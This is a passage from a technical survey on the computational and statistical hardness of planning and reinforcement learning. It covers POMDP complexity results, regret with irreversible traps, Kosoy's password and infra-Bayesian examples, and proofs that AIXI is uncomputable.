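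A proof is difficult because a world written out as complete tables can't store much. In the formula games in which a coin sets some of the variables, recording $n$ settings would take $2^n$ states. Lusena and colleagues make the agent remember the settings instead. At the start, the world stores a randomly chosen variable and a random value for it, both hidden from the agent. The agent and the coin then set all the variables in turn, and the agent sees every setting. If the stored variable is set to a value other than the stored one, the round ends without a reward. Otherwise the agent has to go through the formula clause by clause and report the values again. If it misreports the stored variable, it can never earn another reward. Since the agent doesn't know which variable is stored, it must remember every setting to be sure of avoiding this penalty.

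The formulas in this proof come from a theorem about interactive proofs. For each formula, the agent can win either almost always or almost never. A dishonest agent can still earn something before it gets caught, so Lusena and colleagues repeat the game many times. Suppose there are 20 variables and 1,000 rounds, and the agent's best chance of winning a round honestly is either above 1,023/1,024 or below 1/1,024. In the first case it can earn at least 999 points on average, and in the second at most 41, however it cheats. A planner that could estimate the best value to within a factor of twenty would tell the two cases apart. In general, a polynomial-time planner can guarantee an estimate within some fixed percentage of the best value if and only if P equals PSPACE.

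This strengthens the 1987 result considerably. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* points out that, with rewards between 0 and 1, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had shown hardness only for exponentially small errors, which would hardly matter to an agent.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even with unlimited time to plan in advance, an agent most likely can't carry out an optimal policy using polynomial memory and polynomial time per step. Some games require the agent to win with certainty. If every winnable game of this kind had a winning policy with a short description, then "the agent can win" would mean "there is a short policy that wins against every run of coin flips". That statement has only two layers, a "there is" followed by an "every", while PSPACE contains games with any number of alternating layers. Theorists believe that these layers can't always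 be reduced to two. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* extends the result to approximately optimal policies, under a similar assumption about larger complexity classes.

One response is to look only for policies that are short by design. A memoryless policy reacts only to the latest observation, so it fits in a table with one action per observation. Finding the best one is still NP-complete, a result that Lusena and colleagues credit to Littman and to Mundhenk and colleagues. In the world used to show this, the agent moves through a formula and at each point sees only the name of a variable, which it has to call true or false. If its answer makes that part of the clause true, it moves on to the next clause. If not, it moves to the next variable in the same clause, and it loses if it reaches the end of a clause without making it true. An agent with memory can win easily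 by calling x true in one clause and false in another, but a memoryless agent has to give the same answer every time it sees x, so it can win only if the formula is satisfiable.

Every memoryless policy in this world earns either 0 or 1, so none can come close to the best without matching it. Even finding one that earns at least the average over all memoryless policies is NP-hard, because when the formula is satisfiable, that average is above 0 and only policies that earn 1 reach it. The best memoryless policy may also be far worse than the best policy with memory.

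A little memory can help a lot in some worlds, and in one common test maze a single bit is enough for an optimal policy. But longer policies can be hard even to evaluate. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that calculating the expected reward of a policy with a small description is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE that concerns whether more than half of all possible random outcomes are favourable. A short program can react differently to exponentially many histories, and the planner must add up the rewards from all of them.

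### When there is no deadline

Without a time limit, the problem can become undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether some policy exceeds a given value. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, their theorem covers all the main ways of adding up rewards and holds whether or not the agent can observe anything. If the agent sees the state, the problem can be solved in polynomial time under discounted or average rewards.

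The proof builds on an earlier result about probabilistic automata, devices with finitely many states that read symbols and change state at random. The agent's actions spell out the run of a computer program, step by step. The world has too few states to hold the program's memory, so it can't check the run directly, but it can use random tests that catch errors with high probability when the agent has to repeat the run many times. The agent can then reach its goal with high probability only if the program eventually stops, and no general method can determine whether a program stops.

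Approximation doesn't help if the agent only wants to reach a goal eventually. Even when the best probability of success is guaranteed to be either above 99% or below 1%, no program can always tell which. Approximation does help when rewards are discounted. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step. Everything after step 66 is worth less than 0.01 in total, so a planner can ignore it, solve the 66-step problem and get within 0.01 of the best value. This makes the approximate problem decidable, though still intractable. The theorem still applies to the exact question of which side of a threshold the best value lies on, because the value can be so close to the threshold that no finite calculation settles it.

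### Agents that see different things

Agents can share a goal but each receive their own observations, like two robots that carry a table together and can't talk. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best combination of policies for two or more such agents is NEXPTIME-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in exponential time. NEXPTIME is provably larger than P, so this problem has no polynomial-time solution. If NEXPTIME is also larger than EXPTIME, as most researchers expect, the problem can't be solved in exponential time either.

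The result holds even when the agents' observations together reveal the exact state. If the agents could freely share everything they see, they would act as a single agent in an MDP, and backward induction would find their best policy in polynomial time. The added difficulty therefore comes entirely from the lack of communication.

A single agent can rely on its belief about the world, but here each agent also needs to consider what the others have seen and how they will react. The proof uses the problem of covering an exponentially large board with tiles, subject to rules about which tiles may be neighbours. Two agents each see one random position on the board and have to name a tile for it. If the positions are the same, the tiles have to match, and if the positions are neighbours, the tiles have to follow the rules. Since neither agent knows which position the other has seen, they can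 be certain of success only if they have agreed in advance on a correct tiling of the entire board. The hidden clause works similarly, since the agent's choices have to be right for every test that could be drawn at random.

The table below lists the main results. Except in entries that involve features, the planner receives complete tables, and finite horizons are at most polynomial in the number of states.

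| Setting | Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the state | Find the best policy, with or without a deadline | P-complete |
| Agent sees the state, actions have certain effects, features describe the world | Decide whether a plan reaches the goal | PSPACE-complete |
| Agent sees the state, actions have random effects, features describe the world | Decide whether a plan is likely enough to reach the goal | EXPTIME-complete |
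| Agent sees nothing, finite horizon | Find the best list of actions | NP-complete, and NP-hard to approximate within any fixed percentage |
| Agent sees part of the state, finite horizon | Find the best memoryless policy | NP-complete, and NP-hard to approximate within any fixed percentage |
| Agent sees part of the state, finite horizon | Find the best policy of any kind | PSPACE-complete, and PSPACE-hard to approximate in value |
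| Agent sees part of the state or nothing, no deadline | Decide whether a policy exceeds a given value | Undecidable |
| Two or more agents with separate observations, horizon shorter than the number of states | Find the best combination of policies | NEXPTIME-complete |

*Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) classifies many more combinations of policy type and description. The problems range from ones that parallel computers can solve very quickly to ones that need an exponential amount of memory.

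### The curse of history and the curse of dimensionality

When a single agent can't see the full state, it can hold infinitely many beliefs about it, and the two obvious ways to deal with this fail for different reasons.

The planner can limit itself to the beliefs that the agent might reach. From a known starting belief, each history leads to one belief, so the number of reachable beliefs is finite for any finite horizon. But the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, a problem known as the curse of history. In an MDP, many histories end in the same state, and backward induction treats them alike. In a POMDP, two histories that differ only in an early observation can lead to different beliefs, and that difference may matter much later, as it does for the agent that has to recall the settings of a formula.

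Alternatively, the planner can lay a grid over the set of all beliefs and treat nearby beliefs as equal. If every probability has to be a multiple of one tenth, a world with three states has 66 possible beliefs. With ten states there are 92,378, and with twenty about 20 million. A grid of tenths also becomes too coarse as the number of states grows. If twenty states are equally likely, each has a probability of 5%, halfway between the grid values of 0% and 10%. For a fixed accuracy, the size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of states, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. The term often also refers to the growth in the number of states as features are added, which affects even agents that see everything.

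Dobson and colleagues observe that existing algorithms for general POMDPs either may take exponential time or may return a policy far from the best. A popular shortcut is to act as if the most probable state were the true one. Suppose the robot without a gauge has worked for two steps, is still running and has three steps left. Its battery is low with probability 2/3, so under this rule it charges and earns 4 points on average. If it instead works at all three remaining steps, it earns 4.17 on average. The rule loses little here, but there is no general limit on how much it can lose. Lusena and colleagues conclude that developers should stop looking for an algorithm that is both fast and near-optimal on every POMDP, and that experiments may be the best way to judge how good an approximation is. They add that fast algorithms already come close to the best value in many cases.

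A class of POMDPs can avoid both curses if a small set of summaries is enough to choose good actions. Some researchers assume that each observation can come from only a few states, which keeps the agent's belief concentrated on those states and makes a fine grid practical. Others assume that the distant past soon stops mattering, so the agent can plan with a short window of recent actions and observations. If the observations are informative enough, as in observable and decodable POMDPs, planning takes quasipolynomial rather than exponential time, without any restriction on how the world changes.

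## What does having to learn the world add?

An agent without complete tables has to learn how its world works by acting in it, and extra computing power can't replace that experience. For example, a robot that doesn't know which of two corridors is blocked has to go and look.

Learning is therefore difficult in two separate ways. The statistical difficulty is the amount of experience the agent needs if it has unlimited time to think between actions. The computational difficulty is the time it needs to work out what to do with that experience. Perfect play in chess takes an enormous amount of calculation, even for a player who knows the rules and so has nothing to learn by experiment. Opening a door with an unknown four-digit code takes hardly any calculation but up to 10,000 attempts.

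Many theorems cover only how much experience a learner needs, so it is easy to confuse this with how much computation it needs. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) describes the standard practice of assuming an "oracle", a subroutine that solves a hard problem in one step. One such oracle takes a set of POMDPs and returns the highest reward that any policy could earn in any of them. A learning algorithm that calls this oracle may need little experience, but nobody can run it quickly, because the oracle's task includes ordinary POMDP planning. For POMDPs in general, learning requires prohibitive amounts of both experience and computation in the worst case.

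### Regret

The usual measure of how well an agent learns is regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. For a policy $\pi$ acting in environment $\mu$ for $T$ steps,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\mu(\pi, T) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

The first term is the expected reward of an agent that knew the environment from the start, and the second is the learner's expected reward.

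Suppose one delivery method works 80% of the time and another 60%, and the robot doesn't know which is which. Over 1,000 deliveries, an informed robot averages 800 successes. A robot that tries each method 50 times and then sticks with the one that did better loses an average of 10 successes during the trial and about 2 more afterwards because it sometimes picks the wrong method, so its regret is about 12. A robot that picks a method at random and never changes has an average regret of 100.

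A good learning algorithm has low regret in every environment it might face. Theorists look for a bound on regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Such bounds exist for small MDPs in which the agent can always return to any state it has left.

### Two doors without a way back

Irreversible mistakes can make low regret impossible. Vanessa Kosoy gives an example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which sets out a research programme for a mathematical theory of agents. In one world, action A leads to a bad state and action B to a good one, and the agent can never leave the state it reaches. In a second world, the effects of A and B are swapped.

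Let the good state give a reward of 1 per step and the bad state 0. An agent that chooses A with probability $p$ has a regret of $pT$ in the first world and $(1-p)T$ in the second. These add up to $T$, so the regret is at least $T/2$ in at least one world. The agent can't improve on this by thinking longer, because the worlds look identical until it has made its choice.

*On Planning while Learning* (Safra and Tennenholtz, 1994) describes a similar dilemma and a change that removes it. The change adds one action whose result differs visibly between the two worlds, and a second action that undoes the first. The agent can then find out which world it is in, return to the start and choose correctly, with a regret of 2 in either world. Worlds with traps are therefore still learnable if the agent can recognise the traps before it enters them.

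Kosoy considers it unrealistic to assume that traps don't exist, since jumping off a cliff, for example, is often irreversible. Other agents in the environment make the problem worse because they remember what the learner did.

### The password game

Kosoy's second example has no traps. The agent types an $n$-bit password into a terminal, one bit per step. If the password is wrong, the agent starts again. If it is right, the agent earns 1 point per step for as long as it chooses to stay. Finding a random password takes about $2^{n-1}$ attempts on average, as with the combination lock, except that the unknown is now the world instead of the goal.

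The example rules out a regret bound that might seem reasonable:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \leq C \, K^{\alpha} D^{\beta} T^{\gamma}, \quad \text{with } \gamma < 1.$$

$K$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the world, the length of the shortest program that describes it. $D$ is the diameter, the average number of steps the fastest policy takes to get between the two states that are farthest apart. The other symbols are constants. The hope was that a world with a short description would be quick to learn, because the description is all the information the agent lacks. Kosoy notes that Russo and Van Roy had proved something similar for bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly picks from the same options and its choices don't change the world. They showed that regret grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, another measure of missing information. In her essay *Entropic Regret I*, Kosoy began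 looking for bounds that combine entropy with a second parameter, starting with deterministic worlds without traps.

A password world has a short description, consisting of a few rules and $n$ bits, and its diameter $D$ is less than $2n$. With a 40-bit password and $T = 2^{40}$ steps (about 1.1 trillion), the agent can make at most 27 billion attempts. These cover 2.5% of the passwords, so its expected regret is at least 1.07 trillion. If we allow a generous 1,000 bits for the description length $K$, a bound of $\sqrt{KDT}$ would limit regret to about 300 million. No choice of constants makes such a bound hold for every $n$, because $2^n$ eventually outgrows any power of $n$ multiplied by $2^{\gamma n}$ when $\gamma < 1$. Bounds based on the number of states still hold, but only because the password world has about $2^n$ states.

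Kosoy responds by changing what the agent is compared with. No learner could infer a random password from anything else, so she proposes treating the password as chance and requiring fast learning only for the structured part of the world, such as the rules of the terminal. The comparison agent then has to guess too, and an agent that tries the passwords one by one has no regret on average. She suggests separating structure from randomness with "sophistication", a measure of how much of an object's shortest description is pattern. In 2023 she presented the resulting bound as a hope, without a proof.

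### Doing well on average

When traps make low regret impossible, the agent can still aim for the highest average reward. It starts with a prior $\zeta$, which gives a probability to each hypothesis $h$ about the world. A Bayes-optimal policy maximises

$$\sum_h \zeta(h) \, \mathbb{E}_h^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

In the example with two irreversible actions, suppose the first world has a probability of 80% and the agent has 100 steps. The Bayes-optimal agent chooses B and earns 80 points on average, but it earns nothing if it is in the second world. If a reversible test that takes two steps is available, the agent runs it first and earns 98 points. With fewer than ten steps left, the agent earns more on average by choosing B without testing. Bayes-optimal action therefore determines when the agent should explore and when it should use what it already knows.

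Without traps, an agent can approach this ideal with little computation. *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, a post by Kosoy, gives the example of posterior sampling. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, updates the probabilities and draws again. If the prior is an explicit list of small MDPs, this takes polynomial time, and in the long run it does as well as the Bayes-optimal policy.

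Posterior sampling eventually fails in environments with traps. Suppose pulling a lever causes irreversible ruin under hypotheses with 99% total probability, and gives a small bonus under the remaining 1%. A Bayes-optimal agent never pulls it, but a posterior sampler does whenever it draws a hypothesis that predicts the bonus. The chance of this happening at least once in 100 draws is 63%.

### Why traps make the average hard to maximise

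Kosoy originally left open whether any fast algorithm could come close to Bayes-optimal action when there are traps. She later added that an answer on a question-and-answer site had more or less resolved the question. The problem is NP-hard even if every hypothesis is deterministic, at least for errors up to roughly 1 divided by the number of hypotheses.

A proof construction in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) turns a 3SAT formula into a list of deterministic worlds, one per clause. The agent sets the variables one at a time. As soon as it satisfies the clause for the world it is in, it moves to a good state. If it sets every variable without satisfying that clause, it ends in a bad state, which is a trap if the agent cannot leave.

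The earlier formula has the clauses "x or y or z", "x or not-y or not-z", "not-x or not-y or z" and "not-x or not-y or not-z", and in this example its four worlds are equally likely. If the agent sets x to 0, it succeeds immediately in the last two worlds. Setting y to 0 gives success in the second world, and setting z to 1 gives success in the first. An agent that sets all three variables to 0 gets trapped only in the first world, so it succeeds with probability 3/4.

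Until the agent succeeds, it learns only that it has not succeeded yet, so its policy amounts to one setting of the variables. Its probability of success is the share of clauses that this setting satisfies. A planner with an error below $1/m$ could therefore decide whether a formula with $m$ clauses is satisfiable, as with the blind agent's hidden clause.

The difficulty disappears if the agent gets a second try. A failure means that every part of the clause was false, so the agent can flip all its bits and succeed.

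Combining the construction with a well-known theorem about 3SAT gives a stronger result. The theorem says that even when all the clauses can be satisfied at once, it is NP-hard to find a setting of the variables that satisfies more than 7/8 of them by any fixed margin. Guaranteeing more than 7/8 of the Bayes-optimal reward in these worlds, by any fixed margin, is therefore also NP-hard. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) applies the theorem to a related problem, choosing one policy for a list of MDPs, and finds the same 7/8 limit with only three time steps.

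Kosoy describes the problem as hard even for "a small number" of deterministic hypotheses. This must mean a list short enough to write out, because the problem would be easy for a small number that stayed fixed. In a deterministic world, experience can only rule hypotheses out. With ten hypotheses, there are at most 1,023 possible sets of remaining hypotheses, so the planner can add the current set to the state and use backward induction. This maximum roughly doubles with each additional hypothesis, and the hardness comes from letting the list grow with the size of the problem.

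It also matters whether the hypotheses involve chance. Safra and Tennenholtz studied an agent that has to reach its goal in every deterministic world on a list, like a doctor who has to stabilise a patient without knowing which of several injuries the patient has. They proved that finding such a plan is NP-hard, again with a trap in the construction. But they showed that if a plan exists, there is one short enough for a program to write down and check in polynomial time. Each time the plan branches, it separates some of the remaining worlds from the others, so $s$ worlds lead to at most $s$ courses of events. They suggest that people could propose plans and use a program to find the flaws.

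This partly answers Kosoy's open question from 2023 of whether Bayes-optimal planning is harder than the problems in NP. It isn't when the hypotheses are deterministic, because a random choice among deterministic worlds is a deterministic POMDP with a random starting state, and Bovy and colleagues list planning in such POMDPs as NP-complete. For stochastic hypotheses, *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) reports that finding the exact optimum is PSPACE-hard.

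### Settling for less than the optimum

One response is to ask how close a fast algorithm can get to the Bayes-optimal reward. For many NP-hard problems, theorists know or conjecture the best achievable ratio, and Kosoy suggests looking for one here. In the clause worlds, for example, the limit of 7/8 is exact if every clause contains three different variables, because coin flips already achieve it. An equally precise result for priors in general would be much harder to find, and Kosoy considers it less likely if the exact problem is PSPACE-hard.

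She also proposes starting from behaviour already known to be safe. In every state it can reach this way, the agent knows at least one safe action. By exploring only safe actions, it may discover that others are safe too, and exploring those may reveal still more. In the long run, the agent has to do as well as the best policy that uses only actions whose safety it could discover this way.

In the example with two irreversible actions, if the agent starts with the reversible test as a known safe action, it learns which of A and B is good and can then take it. Without the test, it never learns that either is safe, so it waits forever and earns nothing, while the Bayes-optimal gamble earns 80 points on average. The guarantee still holds because the comparison policy isn't allowed to gamble either.

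Kosoy points out that an agent with a rich prior can rarely be certain that a new action is safe. It would have to accept small risks, and she expects that this would make guaranteeing any kind of optimality intractable again. She also proposes what she calls a metacognitive agent, which learns about the results of computations as well as the outside world.

### Enough data but not enough time

Even without traps, an agent can have all the data it needs and still be unable to use it in a reasonable time. One example is an agent in a world with far too many states to visit. It assumes that the value of an action is a weighted sum of a few known features, much as chess players count a queen as nine pawns and a rook as five. With twenty features, it only has to learn twenty weights, however many states there are.

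In ordinary prediction this assumption solves both problems, because linear regression needs little data and runs quickly, but it doesn't solve both for an agent that has to act. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, Kane, Liu, Lovett and Mahajan (2022) studied worlds in which the values under the best policy are linear in the features. A polynomial number of queries gives the agent enough information to act near-optimally, but no randomised algorithm can learn to act near-optimally in polynomial time unless NP equals RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast randomised program can answer without ever giving a false "yes". Most researchers think NP and RP differ.

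The proof translates logical formulas with at most one satisfying assignment into worlds of this kind. Every action has a deterministic effect, and the number of actions stays fixed as the formulas grow. An agent that learned to act well in such a world would reveal whether the formula has a solution. The data determine what the agent should do, but working that out from the data is as hard as solving the formula.

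Later work strengthened the result under a stronger assumption, the randomised exponential time hypothesis, which holds that even randomised programs need exponential time for 3SAT. Under this assumption, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) proved in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that running time must grow exponentially in the number of features and the horizon. Karimi (2025) showed in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* that, for two natural sets of policies, the problem remains hard even if the values are linear for the whole set and not just for the best policy. It becomes easy if the values are linear for every policy and the agent has a simulator that lets it try any action in any state.

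*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) compares acting with prediction more directly. It considers block MDPs, in which every observation can come from only one hidden state. For example, each photograph a robot takes might match only one room, but the robot first has to learn to recognise the rooms. The paper proves that, for one class of block MDPs, exploring is computationally harder than the matching prediction problem. It also shows that no efficient algorithm can learn to earn high rewards in block MDPs, even if it can call an oracle that solves the prediction problem instantly.

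Their proof assumes that Learning Parities with Noise is hard. In this problem, someone secretly chooses some of, for example, forty positions. Each example consists of forty random bits and a label for whether the number of 1s in the chosen positions is odd, but some labels are wrong. If 10% are wrong, 400 examples are almost certainly enough to identify the chosen subset, because it matches about 90% of the labels and a wrong subset matches about half. But the obvious method has to check about a trillion subsets, and no known method is fast when the number of positions is large. If all the labels were correct, ordinary algebra would solve the problem quickly.

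The 2024 paper argues that a proof that exploration is hard even when prediction is easy is more relevant to practice than a plain hardness theorem. Prediction problems are also hard in the worst case, yet computers often solve them easily. The proof shows that success at prediction doesn't automatically carry over to acting.

### When the true world is not on the list

Regret bounds usually assume that the true world is one of the agent's hypotheses, but a realistic agent can rarely meet this condition. To act well, it needs to find a near-optimal policy for each hypothesis in a reasonable time. Kosoy argues that this is usually possible only if the agent can simulate each hypothesis with little computation. The real world contains the agent itself and much more, so the agent can't simulate it in full. Learning theorists call a problem nonrealizable when the true world is not among the agent's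 hypotheses.

The assumption also fails when agents model one another. If Alice and Bob each predict the other by simulation, neither simulation finishes. Even AIXI, which considers every computable environment, has no hypothesis for a world that contains another AIXI, because that world is uncomputable.

Agnostic learning accepts that every hypothesis is wrong and requires the agent to do well if one of them is nearly right. For a set of hypotheses $H$ and a true world $\mu$, the desired bound has the form

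$$\mathrm{Reg}_\mu(T) \leq f(T) + c \, T \min_{h \in H} d(\mu, h),$$

where $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$, $c$ is a constant and $d$ measures how far apart two worlds are. If $c = 1$ and the closest hypothesis is at a distance of 0.01, the agent may keep losing 0.01 points per step forever, or 10,000 points in a million steps. Kosoy cites a result of this form by Zanette and colleagues, which measures errors in the values of actions instead of errors in the description of the world. She also notes that a Bayes-optimal agent doesn't automatically satisfy an agnostic bound.

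Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy helped develop, lets a hypothesis leave parts of the world open. Each hypothesis is a set $\Theta$ of possible environments, with no probabilities assigned to its members. The agent values a policy by its expected reward in the worst of them, so the best policy for that hypothesis achieves

$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \in \Theta} \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

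Suppose an agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. Every second bit is 1, and the others come from a process too complicated for it to model. The hypothesis "every second bit is 1, and the rest could be anything" is still true. An agent that predicts 1 for every second bit and flips a coin for the rest will average 75 points per 100 bits, whatever the complicated process does. Infra-Bayesian regret is the amount by which a learner falls short of such a guaranteed value. To learn the hypothesis, the agent only has to find the pattern in half of the bits.

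Ordinary Bayesian methods can sometimes do this too. Solomonoff induction, for example, predicts with a mixture of all programs. Kosoy cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that a version of it learns a computable pattern in part of a sequence even if the whole sequence is uncomputable. Extending this result to patterns that involve chance, or to agents that act, was an open problem in 2023.

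An infra-Bayesian guarantee is only as strong as the hypothesis behind it. If the agent knows nothing about any of the bits, it can't guarantee more than 50 points. By 2023 Kosoy had regret bounds for a generalised bandit problem, and she listed full reinforcement learning and the amount of computation the bandit case needs as future work.

Planning for the worst case also adds computational difficulty. In the simplest case, the hypothesis is a finite list of MDPs. Bovy and colleagues report that finding the best worst-case policy for such a list is PSPACE-complete, even though the agent always sees the state and planning for any single MDP on the list takes polynomial time.

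## Why can the universal agent AIXI not be computed, and do time limits help?

An agent that considers only a short list of hypotheses may leave out the true world. AIXI instead considers every environment that a program can generate. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, as a definition of ideal behaviour for an agent with unlimited computing power. No program can carry out AIXI's calculation. Limiting the length and running time of the programs it considers makes the calculation finite, but still far too long for any real computer.

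### Solomonoff's prior

AIXI's weights come from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Imagine a computer that reads its program from a tape of random coin flips and prints a string of bits. Solomonoff's prior gives a string $x$ the probability that the printout starts with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) \text{ starts with } x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

Here $U$ is a universal machine, which can run any program, $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $2^{-|p|}$ is the probability that the coin flips produce $p$. The sum runs over all programs whose output starts with $x$. The shortest programs contribute the most, which makes the sum a mathematical form of Occam's razor. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program contributes about a millionth.

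The predicted probability of a 1 after $x$ is $M(x1)/M(x)$. If a 100-bit program prints the true sequence, $M$ is at least $2^{-100}$ for every beginning of that sequence. Each time the true next bit has a predicted probability of 1/2 or less, $M$ falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence is. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, states the general rule that the number of wrong predictions is at most the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of its shortest program.

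### The AIXI formula

For an agent that acts, each hypothesis is a program $q$ that reads the agent's actions and prints what the agent perceives. A percept $e_i$ consists of an observation and a reward $r_i$. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines AIXI's action at step $k$ as

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q \,:\, q(a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-|q|}.$$

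The alternating maxima and sums are expectimax up to the last step $m$, and "arg max" picks the action with the highest value. The only new part is the last sum, which replaces the known probabilities with the total weight of all programs that would print exactly these percepts, past and future, in response to these actions. This excludes any program that contradicts the agent's experience.

Suppose only two programs fit the past, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so AIXI treats it as 80% likely. If the shorter program predicts that only lever A gives a point and the longer one predicts that only lever B does, then with one step left, A is expected to give 0.8 points and B 0.2. In the full calculation, infinitely many longer programs also fit the past.

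The weights depend on the choice of the machine $U$, and Leike shows that a bad choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. The hypotheses also include programs that, after some action, compute forever without printing another percept. These programs cause much of the difficulty described below.

### Why no program can compute it

A program can approach $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ each time a program $p$ finishes printing $x$. The estimate never falls, but there is no way to tell whether a slow program will still raise it.

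*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof that no other method can compute $M$ either. If one could, a program could use it to print a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the prediction. $M$ would then fall by at least half with every bit. If the program were 500 bits long, $M$ would be $2^{-501}$ or less after 501 bits, but $M$ can never fall below $2^{-500}$ for a sequence printed by a 500-bit program.

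The proof for AIXI is similar. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, another program could generate an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 per step forever after its first deviation. This environment is among AIXI's hypotheses, with some fixed weight $w$. As AIXI acts in it, it learns to predict that its own policy brings no reward, so the value it expects falls below $w$, while deviating is worth at least $w$. AIXI would then have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction. Leike and Hutter show that this holds for every universal machine.

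### Degrees of uncomputability

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by how many alternating "there is" and "for every" clauses are needed to state them, in front of a condition that a program can check.

"This program halts" means that there is a step at which it stops. Problems that can be stated with a single "there is" form the class $\Sigma_1$. "This program prints forever" means that for every number $n$ there is a step by which it has printed $n$ symbols. This statement has two layers, a "for every" followed by a "there is", so the problem is in $\Pi_2$. A problem is in $\Delta_n$ if it can be stated with $n$ layers in two ways, one starting with "there is" and the other with "for every". $\Delta_1$ contains exactly the computable problems.

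$\Delta_2$ contains the limit computable problems, for which a program can output a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. The halting problem is one of them, because a solver can guess "no" while the given program runs and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once, but even after a billion steps, a "no" might not be final. Leike and Hutter compare this to an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever it is interrupted but does not indicate when the answer is correct.

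Whether a program prints forever is not limit computable. A natural method would guess "no" when the program has printed nothing for a long time and "yes" after each new symbol, but its guess might keep switching forever. No method settles on the right answer for every program. Problems above $\Delta_2$ need an oracle that answers halting questions, and each further level needs a stronger oracle.

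### Betting on whether a program halts

AIXI remains incomputable even if its actions only need to be nearly optimal. Leike and Hutter prove this with an environment that first shows the agent a number $n$ and then offers two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The risky action gives a reward of 1 if program number $n$ halts. If the program never halts, the environment never responds and the agent gets no reward. A program can generate this environment, because it only has to run program $n$ and wait.

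They then choose a universal machine that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture of all environments a weight of 1/8. (The weights may add up to less than 1.) Until the agent has seen $n$, the new environment copies the ordinary mixture, so the agent's observations don't change these weights.

If program $n$ halts, the risky action gains ½ × (1 − ½) = 1/4 over the safe one in the new environment. The rest of the mixture can offset at most 1/8, so the risky action is better by at least 1/8 overall. If the program doesn't halt, the safe action gains ½ × (½ − 0) = 1/4 and is also better by at least 1/8 overall. An agent whose value is always within 1/9 of the best must therefore choose the risky action exactly when program $n$ halts. A program that computed this agent's policy would solve the halting problem.

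This proof needs a specially chosen universal machine. For an arbitrary machine, Leike and Hutter prove only that exact AIXI is uncomputable.

### Ties and survival

Leike and Hutter attribute AIXI's additional difficulty to ties between actions and to a definition of value that counts only worlds that last forever.

Possible ties can prevent an agent from identifying the best action, even in a known environment that always responds. Suppose action A gives 1 point with probability 1/2, and action B gives 1 point with a probability that depends on a program. If the program prints 1 and halts at step $t$, B's probability is $1/2 + 2^{-t}$. If it prints 0 and halts at step $t$, the probability is $1/2 - 2^{-t}$. If it never halts, the probability is exactly 1/2. The agent can calculate B's value as accurately as it likes, but while the program is still running, it can't tell whether the actions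 are equally good or which is slightly better. An agent that accepts an error of 0.01 only has to run the program for six steps, because if the program halts later, the difference is at most $2^{-7}$, or about 0.008.

The second cause lies in Hutter's original definition of AIXI for an infinite horizon. Rewards have discount weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \ldots$ with a finite sum, and $\nu(e_{1:m})$ is the probability that the environment produces the percepts $e_{1:m}$ in response to the agent's actions. Up to a constant factor, the original "iterative" value of a policy is

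$$V = \lim_{m \to \infty} \sum_{e_{1:m}} (\gamma_1 r_1 + \cdots + \gamma_m r_m)\, \nu(e_{1:m}).$$

For each $m$, the sum includes only histories that last at least $m$ steps. If the world ends at step 20, its first 19 rewards do not count in the limit. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while the other gives a tiny reward and the world continues with no further rewards. An agent that maximises $V$ chooses the tiny reward. Calculating $V$ also requires finding out whether environments keep responding forever, which is the $\Pi_2$ question of whether a program prints forever.

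Their "recursive" value counts each reward when the agent receives it:

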